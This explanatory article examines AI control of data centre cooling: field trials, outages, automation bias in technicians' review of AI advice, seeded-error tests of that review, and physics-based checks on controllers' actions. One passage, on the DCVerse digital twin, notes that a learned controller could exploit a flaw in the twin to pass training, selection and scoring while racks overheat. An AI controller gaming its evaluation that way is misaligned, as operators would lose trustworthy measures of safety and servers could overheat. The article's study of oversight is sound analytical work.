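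Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14% to 21% and observed no temperature violations. The savings cover only the air-cooling units' energy use, measured relative to the servers'. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which may have shifted some of the work to pumps and chillers that the measurement excluded. The 21% figure also compares a 24-hour run in November with seven and a half hours of conventional control in May. In that comparison, the units' energy use fell from 4.32% to 3.40% of the servers', a saving of about 5 kW in a room whose servers drew 578 kW.

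Two 14-day runs, one for each controller, give stronger evidence of stability. Both controllers kept the air in front of the servers below 25°C, and the learned controller kept temperatures behind the servers more even. But the learned controller ran only four units in that test, and its longest listed run with every unit lasted just over two days. A company that employed some of the authors paid for part of the work.

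The researchers also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where two other learned controllers saved energy but let the air exceed a 22°C limit. A good result for one learned controller therefore doesn't show that another will keep temperatures within limits. Zhan and colleagues had trained theirs with a score that subtracts a penalty for overheating. Unlike a fixed limit, a penalty can only discourage overheating, because a large enough energy saving can outweigh the penalty.

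| | Google data centres | Two commercial sites | Two server rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | DeepMind | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
| Length | A few months at the time of the report | Three months at each site | More than 2,000 hours in total |
| Compared with | No controlled trial described | Tuned rule-based controller, on alternate days | Conventional feedback control, at other times |
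| Energy saving | About 30% | 9% and 13% | 14–21%, air-cooling units only |
| Temperature limits | No count of violations | Some violations, about as many as the conventional controller | No violations observed |

These results do not show a long record of routine use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work with Trane as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centre system as reinforcement learning, for lack of public confirmation from a primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe the two algorithms as similar.

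### Simulated results

Much of the newer work has been tested only in simulation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) trained its controller on a digital twin of a real data centre and required server air to stay between 18°C and 27°C. Shen and colleagues' cooling method for sudden AI workloads had almost no temperature violations, also in simulation. Such tests can include load spikes that no operator would create on purpose, but they can't show how a controller would handle a fault that the simulator leaves out, such as a stuck valve.

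Training a controller in simulation is also safer. In Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), engineers trained an airflow controller on past data and on simulated conditions their data centres had not yet experienced. They judged that a controller learning on live equipment could breach service requirements or even let the servers overheat.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a controller for chilled-water valves that learns on site from the building's own data, within built-in safety limits. The controller's forecasting model has passed a check against eighteen months of readings. This is evidence that the model predicts well, but good prediction is not enough for good control, as the networks that ignored the settings showed.

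Reported savings don't help much in choosing between methods. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%, while simpler rules of thumb saved between 5% and 90%. The studies used different baselines and counted different equipment, so the product with the largest reported percentage may not save a buyer the most.

### What vendors' safety records leave out

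Vigilent has the longest safety record, dating from 2008. According to Smolaks, the company says its product has never caused an outage. If true, this is meaningful evidence that learned control is compatible with reliable service. But the claim is Vigilent's own, and it doesn't include the number of sites, the hours under AI control or how often the fail-safes had to take over.

Deciding whether the AI "caused" an incident also takes judgement. Suppose the AI raises the supply-air setpoint to 24°C, a chiller trips, and the hall overheats before the spare starts. The incident report may name the chiller failure as the cause, even though the hall would not have overheated at 20°C. A more informative record would list every return to fallback control, request blocked by the fixed limits and operator takeover, along with the total hours of operation.

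Energy trials don't fill this gap, because they were designed to measure savings, and a few months without an accident are little evidence about a failure that might happen once in several years. In the trials with Trane, Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every switch between controllers, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. That made the energy comparison fairer, but an engineer would study those same hours to find out whether fallback works. The controllers alternated daily, so each site switched dozens of times, which is useful practice, but the switches were planned and the plants were working normally.

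Public accounts of failures are scarce too. According to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*, a cooling failure overheated one of Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia in May 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes summaries of its largest incidents, but by July its list did not include this one. Without a summary, other operators can't tell whether the control software contributed.

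### The Tokyo cooling failure of 2019

Amazon did publish an account of an earlier failure, in Tokyo on 23 August 2019, which Tech Monitor quotes at length. The control software was conventional, not AI, but the fallback failed in ways that matter for both. The control system ran on several computers so that if one failed, another could take over. During such a handover, a bug in another company's code caused excessive traffic between the control system and the cooling equipment, and the control system stopped responding.

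The cooling equipment should then have run at maximum, but some of it shut down instead, according to The Stack's *aws outage halts coinbase trades*. Engineers tried a "purge" mode, which quickly expels hot air, but that also failed. The staff could see very little of the cooling system's condition, so they had to inspect and reset equipment by hand. They found that some of the small controllers that ran the air-handling units had stopped responding.

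Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, an incident notice from one of Amazon's customers, reproduces Amazon's timeline. Several of the site's redundant cooling systems failed together because they depended on the same control system. Servers began shutting down from the heat at 12:36 pm Tokyo time, and some of the hardware never recovered after the chillers came back at 3:21 pm.

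If AI had been choosing the setpoints in Tokyo, switching it off would not have helped, because the conventional controls that would have taken over had failed. Google's design also relies on conventional controls. Its local control system checks the AI's commands and takes over when the AI stops, so a fault there could disable both protections. The override that forces full cooling in a hot room should therefore run on separate hardware with its own temperature sensor.

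Afterwards, Amazon disabled the type of handover that had triggered the bug and trained local staff to recognise and fix the problem. An operator can look for such faults earlier by causing failures on purpose, at low load and with technicians standing by. In the example hall, the operator could disconnect the AI, freeze its output at an old value, send a setpoint of 30°C, and then switch off the site-wide control system. Each time, they would check whether the fans and chillers go to the intended state, how long that takes, and whether staff can still see the temperatures.

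The operator would have to repeat some of these tests whenever it loosens the limits. If it raises the limit from 21°C to 24°C because the hall has run stably for months, the time before the hall overheats after a chiller trip falls from about 12 minutes to six. A spare chiller that takes ten minutes to start would then be too slow.

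## Can a technician's review catch wrong advice?

Fixed limits cover setpoints but not advice to isolate a chiller or open a breaker. People on both sides of the dispute want a qualified person to check that kind of advice before anyone acts on it. How much protection this check gives depends on how often the reviewer notices wrong advice.

### What a proper check involves

A technician who accepts the advice "stop chiller 3" because it sounds plausible has not tested it. To validate it, they have to know the equipment well enough to predict what will happen when the chiller stops and when it has to restart. They also need at least one piece of information that did not come from the adviser or the sensors that feed it, time to collect that information, the authority to refuse the advice without asking anyone, and something safe to do instead.

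In the example hall, the safe alternative is to leave all three chillers running while the technician spends ten minutes on these checks:

| Check | Where the technician looks | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Heat load | Gauges on the chilled-water pipes, or a clamp meter at the switchboard | Two chillers can't remove that much heat |
| Chiller status | The control panels on all three machines | Chiller 1 or 2 has a fault, or automatic start is off on chiller 3 |
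| Weather | An outdoor thermometer and the forecast | A warm, humid night, when cooling towers work less well |
| Maintenance | The permit board and the shift leader | Someone is about to work on a running chiller or a cooling tower |

The technician can calculate the heat load with a simple multiplication, using the cooling water's flow rate and temperature rise. Each kilogram of water carries away 4.19 kJ for every degree it warms. If 30 kg flows through the hall's cooling coils each second and comes back 8.4°C warmer, the heat load is 30 × 4.19 × 8.4, or about 1,056 kW, which is too much for two chillers. At the adviser's figure of 800 kW of computing, the water would warm by only 6.7°C. A decent thermometer can show the 1.7°C difference, so the technician can discover that the power meter reads low.

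A technician who opens the adviser's own trend chart instead will learn nothing new, even though doing so feels like a check, because the chart uses the same faulty meter and will also show 800 kW.

### Experiments on people and automated advice

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem that the automation failed to flag, and a commission error by following wrong advice. Approving bad advice about chiller 3 would be a commission error.

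The experiments closest to this job used simulated process plants. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some saw the system miss faults during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail relied less on its alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they followed wrong diagnoses just as often. Across this experiment and two related ones, 20% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis that they could have cross-checked.

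Automated aids can still improve performance overall. In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people did better with an aid than under manual control, on both their main task and a secondary one. But in another process-control simulation, participants who had come to depend on an aid lost much more accuracy when it gave a wrong answer than when it stopped working altogether.

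People also ignore advice. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. After an hour of training, they dealt with three scenarios, including a failed nitrogen valve. One of the four groups had an AI system that suggested what to do. Many in that group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through a procedure, when they were also least able to check its suggestions. These observations show how people use such advice, but experimenters would have to make some of it wrong on purpose to measure how often people catch errors.

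There is even less evidence from power grid operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a trial of a neural network that recommends how to keep a grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. The trial measures how long the operator takes, how many changes they make, how far the grid exceeds its limits, and how the operator's heartbeat varies under mental load. The paper reports results from only one participant, in a pilot. It also notes that operators can often keep the grid within its limits in several ways, which makes it hard to mark a decision right or wrong.

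Studies in aviation and medicine give clearer error rates, though the work is different. *Automation* compares people doing the same flight tasks with and without an automated aid. When the aid worked, it reports 88.67% accuracy for people with the aid and 83.68% for those without it. But people with the aid missed events that it had failed to flag. When an automated checklist in a flight simulator told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If clinicians would otherwise misjudge 20 cases in 100, they would misjudge about 25 when given wrong advice.

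Reviewers can miss wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation, which should help by giving them something specific to disagree with. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was badly wrong, their performance collapsed, even if they could see explanatory data that didn't support it. In the example hall, an explanation would probably help even less, because it would cite the faulty meter and so support the wrong advice.

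Many participants in this research were students or volunteers with little at stake, so the results may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Several of the other studies used paid online workers, who have a reason to hurry.

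Military research has found that people can trust AI too little as well as too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same is true of plant work, technicians may be most likely to over-rely on AI just after a short introductory course.

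An experienced technician in a familiar plant is probably better at catching wrong advice than a student at a simulator. But the technician will be given wrong advice much less often than people are in experiments.

### Fifty errors in 10,000 recommendations

Suppose an AI adviser makes 10,000 recommendations, one an hour for about fourteen months, and 50 of them are wrong. Technicians catch 80% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones. That catch rate would match the best result in the process-control experiments, where at least 20% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

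| Recommendation | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,452 | 498 | 9,950 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 9,462 | 538 | 10,000 |

Review reduces the number of wrong recommendations that get through from 50 to ten. But only 40 of the 538 rejections, about 7%, are justified, so the technicians reject about twelve sound recommendations for each error they catch.

It is hard to stay alert for errors this rare. A wrong recommendation arrives about once every eight days, so if four technicians share the shifts equally, each sees one about once a month. A technician who accepted every recommendation without checking would be right 99.5% of the time, compared with about 94.9% for the careful technicians. A manager who scored staff by how often their decisions were correct would therefore rank the technician who never checks above the careful ones.

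After so many needless refusals, the technicians will be tempted to refuse fewer recommendations. Suppose they halve needless refusals to about 249, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. Then 20 wrong recommendations get through instead of ten. The site's energy figures improve, and nobody notices a problem until one of the extra errors coincides with a chiller trip.

Needlessly refusing advice such as stopping chiller 3 costs little. If each needless refusal wastes $16 of electricity, 498 of them cost about $8,000, or $200 for each error caught. Managers who want technicians to really check such advice should tell them how little these refusals cost, and should not count refusals against them.

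The example also helps in interpreting the West Point result, because which mistake is more common depends on how often the advice is wrong. The technicians in the example misjudge 20% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of right ones, but their needless refusals still outnumber missed errors by about 50 to one because most recommendations are right.

The ten errors that get through may also have a common cause. The technicians might catch all 40 errors that someone walking round the plant could see, but none of the ten that come from a meter both they and the AI rely on. A second reviewer who caught 80% of those ten would leave only two, but would have to check something different to do so. If both reviewers read the same screen, all ten could still get through.

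### How few people may have to act, and how fast

All of this assumes that a competent technician is available for every check. In the 2026 Uptime survey, Donnellan and colleagues found that 33% of operators had trouble keeping staff, on top of the 53% who struggled to fill vacancies. Operators also reported skills gaps in the jobs that would do the reviewing:

| Area | Operators reporting a skills gap, 2026 |
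|---|---|
| Electrical | 38%, up 13 percentage points since 2023 |
| Junior and mid-level operations | 38% |
| Operations management | 35% |
| Mechanical | 34% |

Staff turnover makes skill loss worse. A technician who ran the cooling by hand for ten years will lose some skill after the adviser takes over the calculations, but will still remember how the plant behaves. A replacement hired later may never have decided which chillers to run. Donnellan and colleagues report that senior data centre staff are retiring. These staff are the most likely to have run a plant without AI. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, say that AI systems for power grids, railways and air traffic must preserve human skills as automation takes over more of the thinking.

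Microsoft's cooling failure in Sydney on 30 August 2023, which involved a fault in conventional controls, shows what a small team can face. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels are data centers at risk of unnecessary outages* quotes Microsoft's review. At 08:41 UTC, early evening in Sydney, a lightning strike 18 miles away caused the utility voltage to dip, and chillers shut down in several data centres. Some restarted automatically, but staff had to go up to the roofs to restart the other 13 one by one. When they reached the last five, the water in that loop was so warm that the chillers' self-protection blocked a restart.

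Those five chillers served two data halls that needed at least four to stay cool. The halls had two standby chillers, but only one started, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*. Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) reports that monitoring alerted the storage and database teams to failures at 10:30, that repeated attempts to restart the five chillers had failed by 11:15, and that at 11:34, just under three hours after the voltage dipped, Microsoft decided to shut down the equipment in both halls.

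Early coverage focused on the size of the team. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reported that Microsoft called staffing "insufficient" in its preliminary review, and Microsoft temporarily raised the night team from three people to seven. The company later explained that other staff were on site, and the three were only those available to reset chillers. In its final review, it concluded that the original team would have been large enough if it had restarted the chillers with the highest heat load first.

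An AI adviser could recommend such a restart order, but the people on the roofs would have had no time to review it. If checking the recommendation for each of the 13 restarts had taken ten minutes, three people sharing the work would each have spent more than 40 minutes on it. Engineers would therefore have to review the order in advance, and staff would have to practise it. Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centre operations in the Asia-Pacific region, argued that nobody should have had to intervene, because software should have restarted the chillers. Microsoft has since changed its chiller management system to do that.

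Mussi and colleagues describe a measure, the Last Time To Decide, that shows when a review is possible. It is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. In the example hall, with a setpoint of 24°C, the deadline is about six minutes after a running chiller trips. If chiller 3 needs three minutes to produce useful cooling, someone has to decide within three minutes of the trip, which is too soon for a ten-minute check. If chiller 3 needs twelve minutes, the last time to decide was six minutes before the trip, so only a review done before chiller 3 goes on standby can help.

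### Better screens and better training

Control room designers reply that reviewers often fail because their tools are bad. The formaldehyde experiment by Amazu and colleagues supports them. Participants whose alarms were not ranked by priority took longer to react, and some of them opened the wrong procedure. One participant, trying to close a window, pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue. Ranking the alarms and giving them familiar colours made a big difference.

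*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a technician can accept advice with one click but must fill in a form to refuse it, more errors will probably get through. A better screen could require the same short entry either way, such as the return-water temperature from the gauge on the pipe, so that the technician has to visit the plant even to accept the advice.

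Another approach is to offer several options instead of a single answer. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster report in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that TenneT, a European grid operator, already uses an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, which they say reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

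For the example hall, such a screen might compare three options at a load of 800 kW. If all three chillers keep running, the hall saves nothing but stays cool when one trips. With chiller 3 on standby, the hall saves 20 kW and has about 14 minutes to recover if a running chiller trips at a setpoint of 20°C, or about six at 24°C. A technician can challenge that comparison much more easily than the instruction "stop chiller 3". But if the true load is 1 MW, the figures for all three options are wrong, and choosing carefully among them won't help.

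The evidence for training is more mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a finding that less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. But Bahner and colleagues found that seeing missed alarms in training did not help people reject wrong diagnoses. Trainees may have to practise on wrong advice to get better at rejecting it. A course that only warns technicians that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

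### How to test the review

A data centre operator can test its own technicians instead of guessing from experiments on nursing students. The most direct method is to mix deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and count how many of the wrong ones the technicians reject. Ordinary operation can't provide that figure, because errors that technicians miss go unnoticed if they do no harm.

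The test must not put the plant at risk. If a technician accepts a recommendation with a seeded error, a supervisor has to step in before anyone touches the chiller. The errors should be believable, such as a load figure that is 20% low or advice to stop chiller 3 an hour before a contractor isolates chiller 1. Anyone would refuse advice to stop all three chillers, so including it would inflate the catch rate.

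Measuring the catch rate also takes time. If technicians catch eight of ten seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 49% and 94%. If they catch 40 of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. Seeding one error a week gives about 50 in a year, but roughly doubles the number of wrong recommendations the technicians see. That will probably make them more alert, so the measured rate is likely to overstate how many errors they would normally catch. The operator should also count how often technicians refuse correct recommendations, because a technician who refused everything would catch every error.

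In a second test, technicians record their own decision before they see the AI's answer. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* first made their own identification, so the researchers could see who switched. If technicians judge 46 of 50 test cases correctly on their own but only 40 after seeing wrong advice, they gave up a right answer in at least six cases. The first judgements can also show that technicians are losing skill, for example if their score without advice falls from 46 to 38 over a year. Recording a decision takes time, so the operator could ask for it only when the advice would reduce spare capacity.

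Switching off the AI adviser during drills tests whether staff can still run the plant. Staff could work a shift without it, then diagnose a simulated chiller trip while someone times them. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that a well-scripted drill might have helped the team in Sydney, or shown that the team needed more people.

The results are most useful when the operator breaks them down by type of error. If technicians catch 90% of the seeded errors that involve maintenance but only 20% of those that involve a faulty meter, a second meter will probably help more than another day of training.

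## Physics-based models: how they check advice and where they fail

A technician reviewing the advice to stop chiller 3 has to predict how the hall would behave if another chiller then tripped. The plant's records may contain no such trip. A physics-based model can calculate the result in advance, without risk to the servers, and can do so for every recommendation.

### Trying the action in a model first

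The best argument for this kind of check is that conservation of energy has no exceptions. Any heat that enters the hall and doesn't leave must warm something. In its simplest form:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt}=P_{\text{heat}}-Q_{\text{cooling}}$$

Here T is the temperature, P is the heat produced, Q is the heat removed, and C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the hall by one degree. Suppose an optimiser forecasts that the hall will stay at 24°C with two chillers running and an IT load of 1 MW. The equipment produces 1,053 kW of heat, and two chillers remove at most 1,000 kW. At least 53 kW would remain to warm the hall, so software can reject the advice, however well the optimiser has matched past records.

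A model trained only on records has no such restriction. In *Kalibre*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020) note that those records rarely include a cooling failure, whereas the same energy balance applies before and after a trip.

Advice that fails the heat balance is wrong, but advice that passes may still let the hall overheat, because the equation doesn't describe how cold air reaches each rack or how long chiller 3 takes to start. The check also depends on the power reading, so a faulty meter would make the result unreliable.

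### From heat balances to learned surrogates

The equation above treats the whole hall as one lump. Other heat-balance models divide it into several lumps, such as the air, the racks and the water, and track the heat that passes between them. Shen and colleagues used ten rack zones in their simulated hall and predicted each zone's temperature five minutes ahead from its current temperature, its power and the temperature of the air entering it. Their controller typically took about 12 seconds to choose settings with this model. But they assumed the air in the cold aisle was perfectly mixed, so every rack in the model takes in air at the same temperature.

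Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) does not make that assumption. It divides the room into small cells and solves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how air moves, along with an energy balance for each cell. The resulting map can show hot air flowing over the top of a rack and back into the servers. Engineers mainly use CFD to design halls, because one calculation for a large hall can take hours or days.

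A surrogate is a fast model trained to imitate a slow one. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a 60-rack hall in Singapore. The team ran 500 CFD simulations with different supply-air temperatures and server powers, trained a neural network on 400 of them and kept 50 for the final test. The network produced a temperature map in about 0.01 seconds, while the simulator took five minutes. Its median error was 0.18°C, and most errors were within 2.5°C. Both figures compare the network with the simulator, not with thermometers in the hall.

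Cao and colleagues also penalised the network during training when its predictions broke conservation of mass or energy at the servers. Like the overheating penalty that Zhan and colleagues used for their controller, this penalty discourages violations but can't rule them out, so a surrogate's answer still needs to be checked with a separate energy balance.

Hybrid models combine physical equations with values learned from data. These values can be numbers that engineers haven't measured, such as the multiplier in a fan's power equation, or corrections for effects the equations leave out.

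Wang and colleagues tested a hybrid model on a week of data from a data centre in Malaysia, fitting it to five days and predicting the other two. Its average errors for air temperature, humidity, water flow and cooling power were within 5%, compared with 7% to 9% for a model trained on data alone. This supports the hybrid approach, but a two-day test can't show how accurate either model would be during a heatwave or a chiller trip.

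The same article claims that the hybrid model's controller would cut carbon emissions by up to 200 kilotons a year, but a saving on cooling alone can't be that large. The site's servers can draw at most 18,350 kW, or about 161 GWh a year. At the article's emission factor of 0.758 kg per kWh, that electricity would produce about 122 kilotons.

### How the DCVerse twin checks an action

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes how a digital twin could check actions while a plant is running. One loop connects the plant to its twin, and the other connects the twin to a collection of learned controllers. The process has six steps:

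1. Engineers build the twin from the hall's layout and the manufacturers' data for its pumps, fans and chillers, then adjust it until it matches past records.
2. They train several controllers in the twin and discard those that waste energy or break the temperature and humidity limits.
3. While the plant runs, new sensor readings keep the twin's temperatures current and correct its parameters as equipment ages.
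4. The remaining controllers propose actions, and the twin simulates each one. If an action would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted action.
5. The software picks the best result. An expert can then approve it, change it or choose a more conservative setting, although the design makes this review optional.
6. The plant carries out the action, and the cycle starts again from step 3.

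After calibration, the twin's average errors ranged from 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.9% for pump power. The paper mentions no separate test period, so these figures may only measure how well the twin fits the records engineers used to calibrate it.

The paper's savings figures also come from the twin. A controller that adjusted only the air-handling units saved about 3.1% of the cooling system's energy compared with conventional rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature saved about 4.1%. Both kept the air entering the servers within limits throughout. But the engineers used the same twin to train the controllers, reject the bad ones and score the rest, so a controller that exploited a mistake in the twin could pass all three stages.

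The winning controllers ran the fans more slowly than the conventional rules did. In a real hall, if the air-handling units supply less air than the servers need, the servers can draw in hot air to make up the difference. A twin that left out this effect would show a saving and no violations, while some racks in the hall overheated.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* argues that the twin's errors shrink as it takes in more data. That is reasonable for conditions the plant regularly experiences. But the paper also notes that records from routine, rule-based control have little variety, and another ten years of them would add nothing about a trip that never occurred.

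### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

The replacement in step 4 is the work of a safety layer, which is software that changes an unsafe action by as little as possible. If a is the proposed action, the layer chooses

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}}\lVert a'-a\rVert_2$$

which means the action in the permitted set that lies the shortest distance from a. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) gives a simple way to do this. A neural network, trained beforehand, estimates how much each setting will affect the temperature (or some other quantity with a limit) over the next time step. The layer treats those effects as straight lines, so the correction needs only a few lines of code.

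Suppose the hottest rack in the example hall takes in air at 26°C and the limit is 27°C. The AI proposes to raise the supply-air temperature by 2°C and slow the fans by 10 percentage points. According to the model, the rack warms by 0.6°C for each degree added to the supply air and by 0.8°C for each 10-point cut in fan speed. The proposal would therefore warm the rack by 2°C, putting it 1°C over the limit. The layer divides the correction between the two settings in proportion to their effects. It raises the supply air by 1.4°C and slows the fans by 2 points, which leaves the rack at exactly 27°C.

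Which action is nearest depends on how the units are scaled. This calculation treats 1°C of supply air temperature and 10 points of fan speed as equal distances. If an engineer treated 1°C and 1 point as equal instead, the layer would raise the supply air temperature by only about 0.4°C and slow the fans by nearly 10 points. Both actions satisfy the model, but the second relies much more on its airflow predictions, so engineers have to choose the scale deliberately. The layer cannot partly follow advice to stop chiller 3, so if stopping it is unsafe according to the model, the layer leaves the chiller running.

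A model that predicts only one step ahead would probably pass that advice, because nothing bad happens in the first few minutes. The danger comes from a later trip, so the layer would have to simulate that trip too.

The layer in *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) permits cooling actions based on a building's steady state, the temperature at which it would eventually settle. Putting chiller 3 on standby would pass such a check even with a trip included, because two chillers end up running again and the hall settles at a safe temperature. The hall could still go past 27°C while chiller 3 was starting. The paper also used its fitted thermal model as the simulated building, so its evaluation couldn't show what the layer does when the model is wrong.

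### Getting the direction right

Some models get the direction of an effect obviously wrong. If a site's busiest days happen to be its coldest, a model trained on the records could learn that more server heat requires less cooling power. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by never letting the prediction fall when a chosen input rises.

*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) applied such constraints to a year of ten-minute records from Frontier, a water-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States. The model predicted the power drawn by the cooling and other supporting equipment, and its prediction could not fall when server power, coolant flow or heat increased. The average error on the test records was 26 kW, or about 4%.

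Choosing the test records at random made the test easy, because a test record from 10:10 will usually fall between training records from 10:00 and 10:20, when conditions were almost the same. Training on nine months of data and testing on the other three would have been a harder and more informative test.

Jadhav and Liu then counted any power use above the model's prediction as waste, which came to 85 MWh over the year. But the model's ordinary errors would produce almost the same total, so the calculation can't separate wasted energy from slight underprediction. The errors averaged about 21 kW across the training and test records. If half of that was power use above the prediction, it would add up to about 86 MWh over the 8,300 hours of data.

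Next they replayed the year with slightly warmer water and slightly less flow, and estimated the savings in three ways:

| Savings counted | Energy saved in the year |
|---|---|
| Every change that passed the physical limits | 126.8 MWh |
| The same, but never more than the waste found at that time | 82.1 MWh |
| Only changes in familiar conditions, large enough to matter and not too frequent | 13.4 MWh |

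The replay kept the returning water at its recorded temperature. If the flow falls by 5% and the temperatures stay the same, the water carries away 5% less heat, even though the servers produce as much as before. In the real plant, the returning water would get warmer. The researchers limited the amount of missing heat, but the constraint makes the remaining gap more of a problem. Since less heat can never raise the predicted power, some of the predicted saving may come from the missing heat. The constraint also sets no minimum size for an effect, so a model that predicted a rise of 0.1°C after a chiller trip would pass even if the true rise was 6°C.

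### What the models leave out

A CFD model needs an accurate layout. If someone leaves out a blanking panel, the plate that covers an empty slot in a rack, hot air can flow through a gap that the model doesn't contain. All 500 simulations by Cao and colleagues used the same layout. Wang and colleagues warn that such models can become obsolete when staff install new equipment or change the barriers between hot and cold air.

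Even with the right layout, engineers don't know many of the inputs. Wang, Tan and colleagues studied two working halls, each with thousands of servers. The airflow through a server depends on its internal fans. Specifications often omit this airflow, and measuring it by hand on every machine would take too long. The researchers therefore had software search for airflow values that made the CFD model agree with the temperature sensors. Their method trains a surrogate on CFD results, uses it to find better airflow values, runs the CFD model with them, checks the result against the sensors, and repeats.

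After about five hours of computing, the average error was 0.81°C in one hall and 0.75°C in the other. An expert who adjusted the same models by hand reached average errors of 1.32°C and 1.1°C. Uncalibrated models can be much less accurate, and the paper cites errors of up to 5°C for manually built ones.

These averages cover only the tens of places in each hall that have sensors. With thousands of unknown airflows and tens of readings, many sets of airflow values can fit the readings equally well. Suppose two 10 kW racks blow their hot air past one shared sensor, and together they draw 2 cubic metres of air a second. The mixed air is 8.3°C warmer than the air that went in, whether each rack draws 1 cubic metre a second or one draws 1.4 and the other 0.6, so the sensor reading is the same. In the uneven case, the air warms by 5.9°C in the first rack and 13.8°C in the second. A model calibrated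 to the even split would match the sensor reading exactly but fail to identify the rack most likely to overheat.

The *Kalibre* models also calculate only steady states, so they can't show how quickly a hall warms after a trip. Wang and colleagues note that CFD packages don't account for the associated cooling plant failure. They propose fast models that simulate the hall and the chillers together over time.

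Models often omit control logic too. In Microsoft's Sydney outage, five chillers did not restart because their water had become too warm. A model with accurate heat equations but without this lockout would have predicted that the chillers would restart and the halls would recover. Models often also omit faults such as a stuck valve or an unresponsive controller. Engineers can add each of these to a model, but only if they think of it.

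Physics-based models are also weak in conditions outside their calibration data. Cao and colleagues trained their surrogate on supply-air temperatures from 18°C to 24°C. After a chiller trip, the supply air could reach 30°C, where the 0.18°C median error doesn't apply.

A surrogate also inherits its simulator's errors. At any one place in the hall:

$$|\text{surrogate}-\text{hall}|\;\le\;|\text{surrogate}-\text{simulator}|+|\text{simulator}-\text{hall}|$$

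If the simulator gives 24°C for a rack that is really at 29°C, a surrogate that matches the simulator perfectly will also give 24°C. Training a surrogate on more simulations can only bring it closer to the simulator's wrong answer, so only thermometers in the hall can reveal the simulator's error.

### What a calibration score measures

The published errors are hard to compare, because each study checked its model against something different:

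| Source | Model | Checked against | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Tan and colleagues | Calibrated CFD, two halls | Temperature sensors, steady state | 0.81°C and 0.75°C on average |
| Cao and colleagues | Surrogate, one hall | 50 simulations | 0.18°C median, most within 2.5°C |
| Wang and colleagues | Hybrid, hall and chillers | Two days of plant data | Within 5% on average |
| *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* | Digital twin of a cooling system | Plant records, no separate test period mentioned | 0.5% to 2.9% on average |
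| Jadhav and Liu | Constrained decision trees | Ten-minute records chosen at random from the same year | 26 kW on average |

Percentage errors can be misleading for temperatures. An error of 5% at 30°C is 1.5°C, which is half the margin when the hall is 3°C below its limit. The same error is only about 0.5% on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

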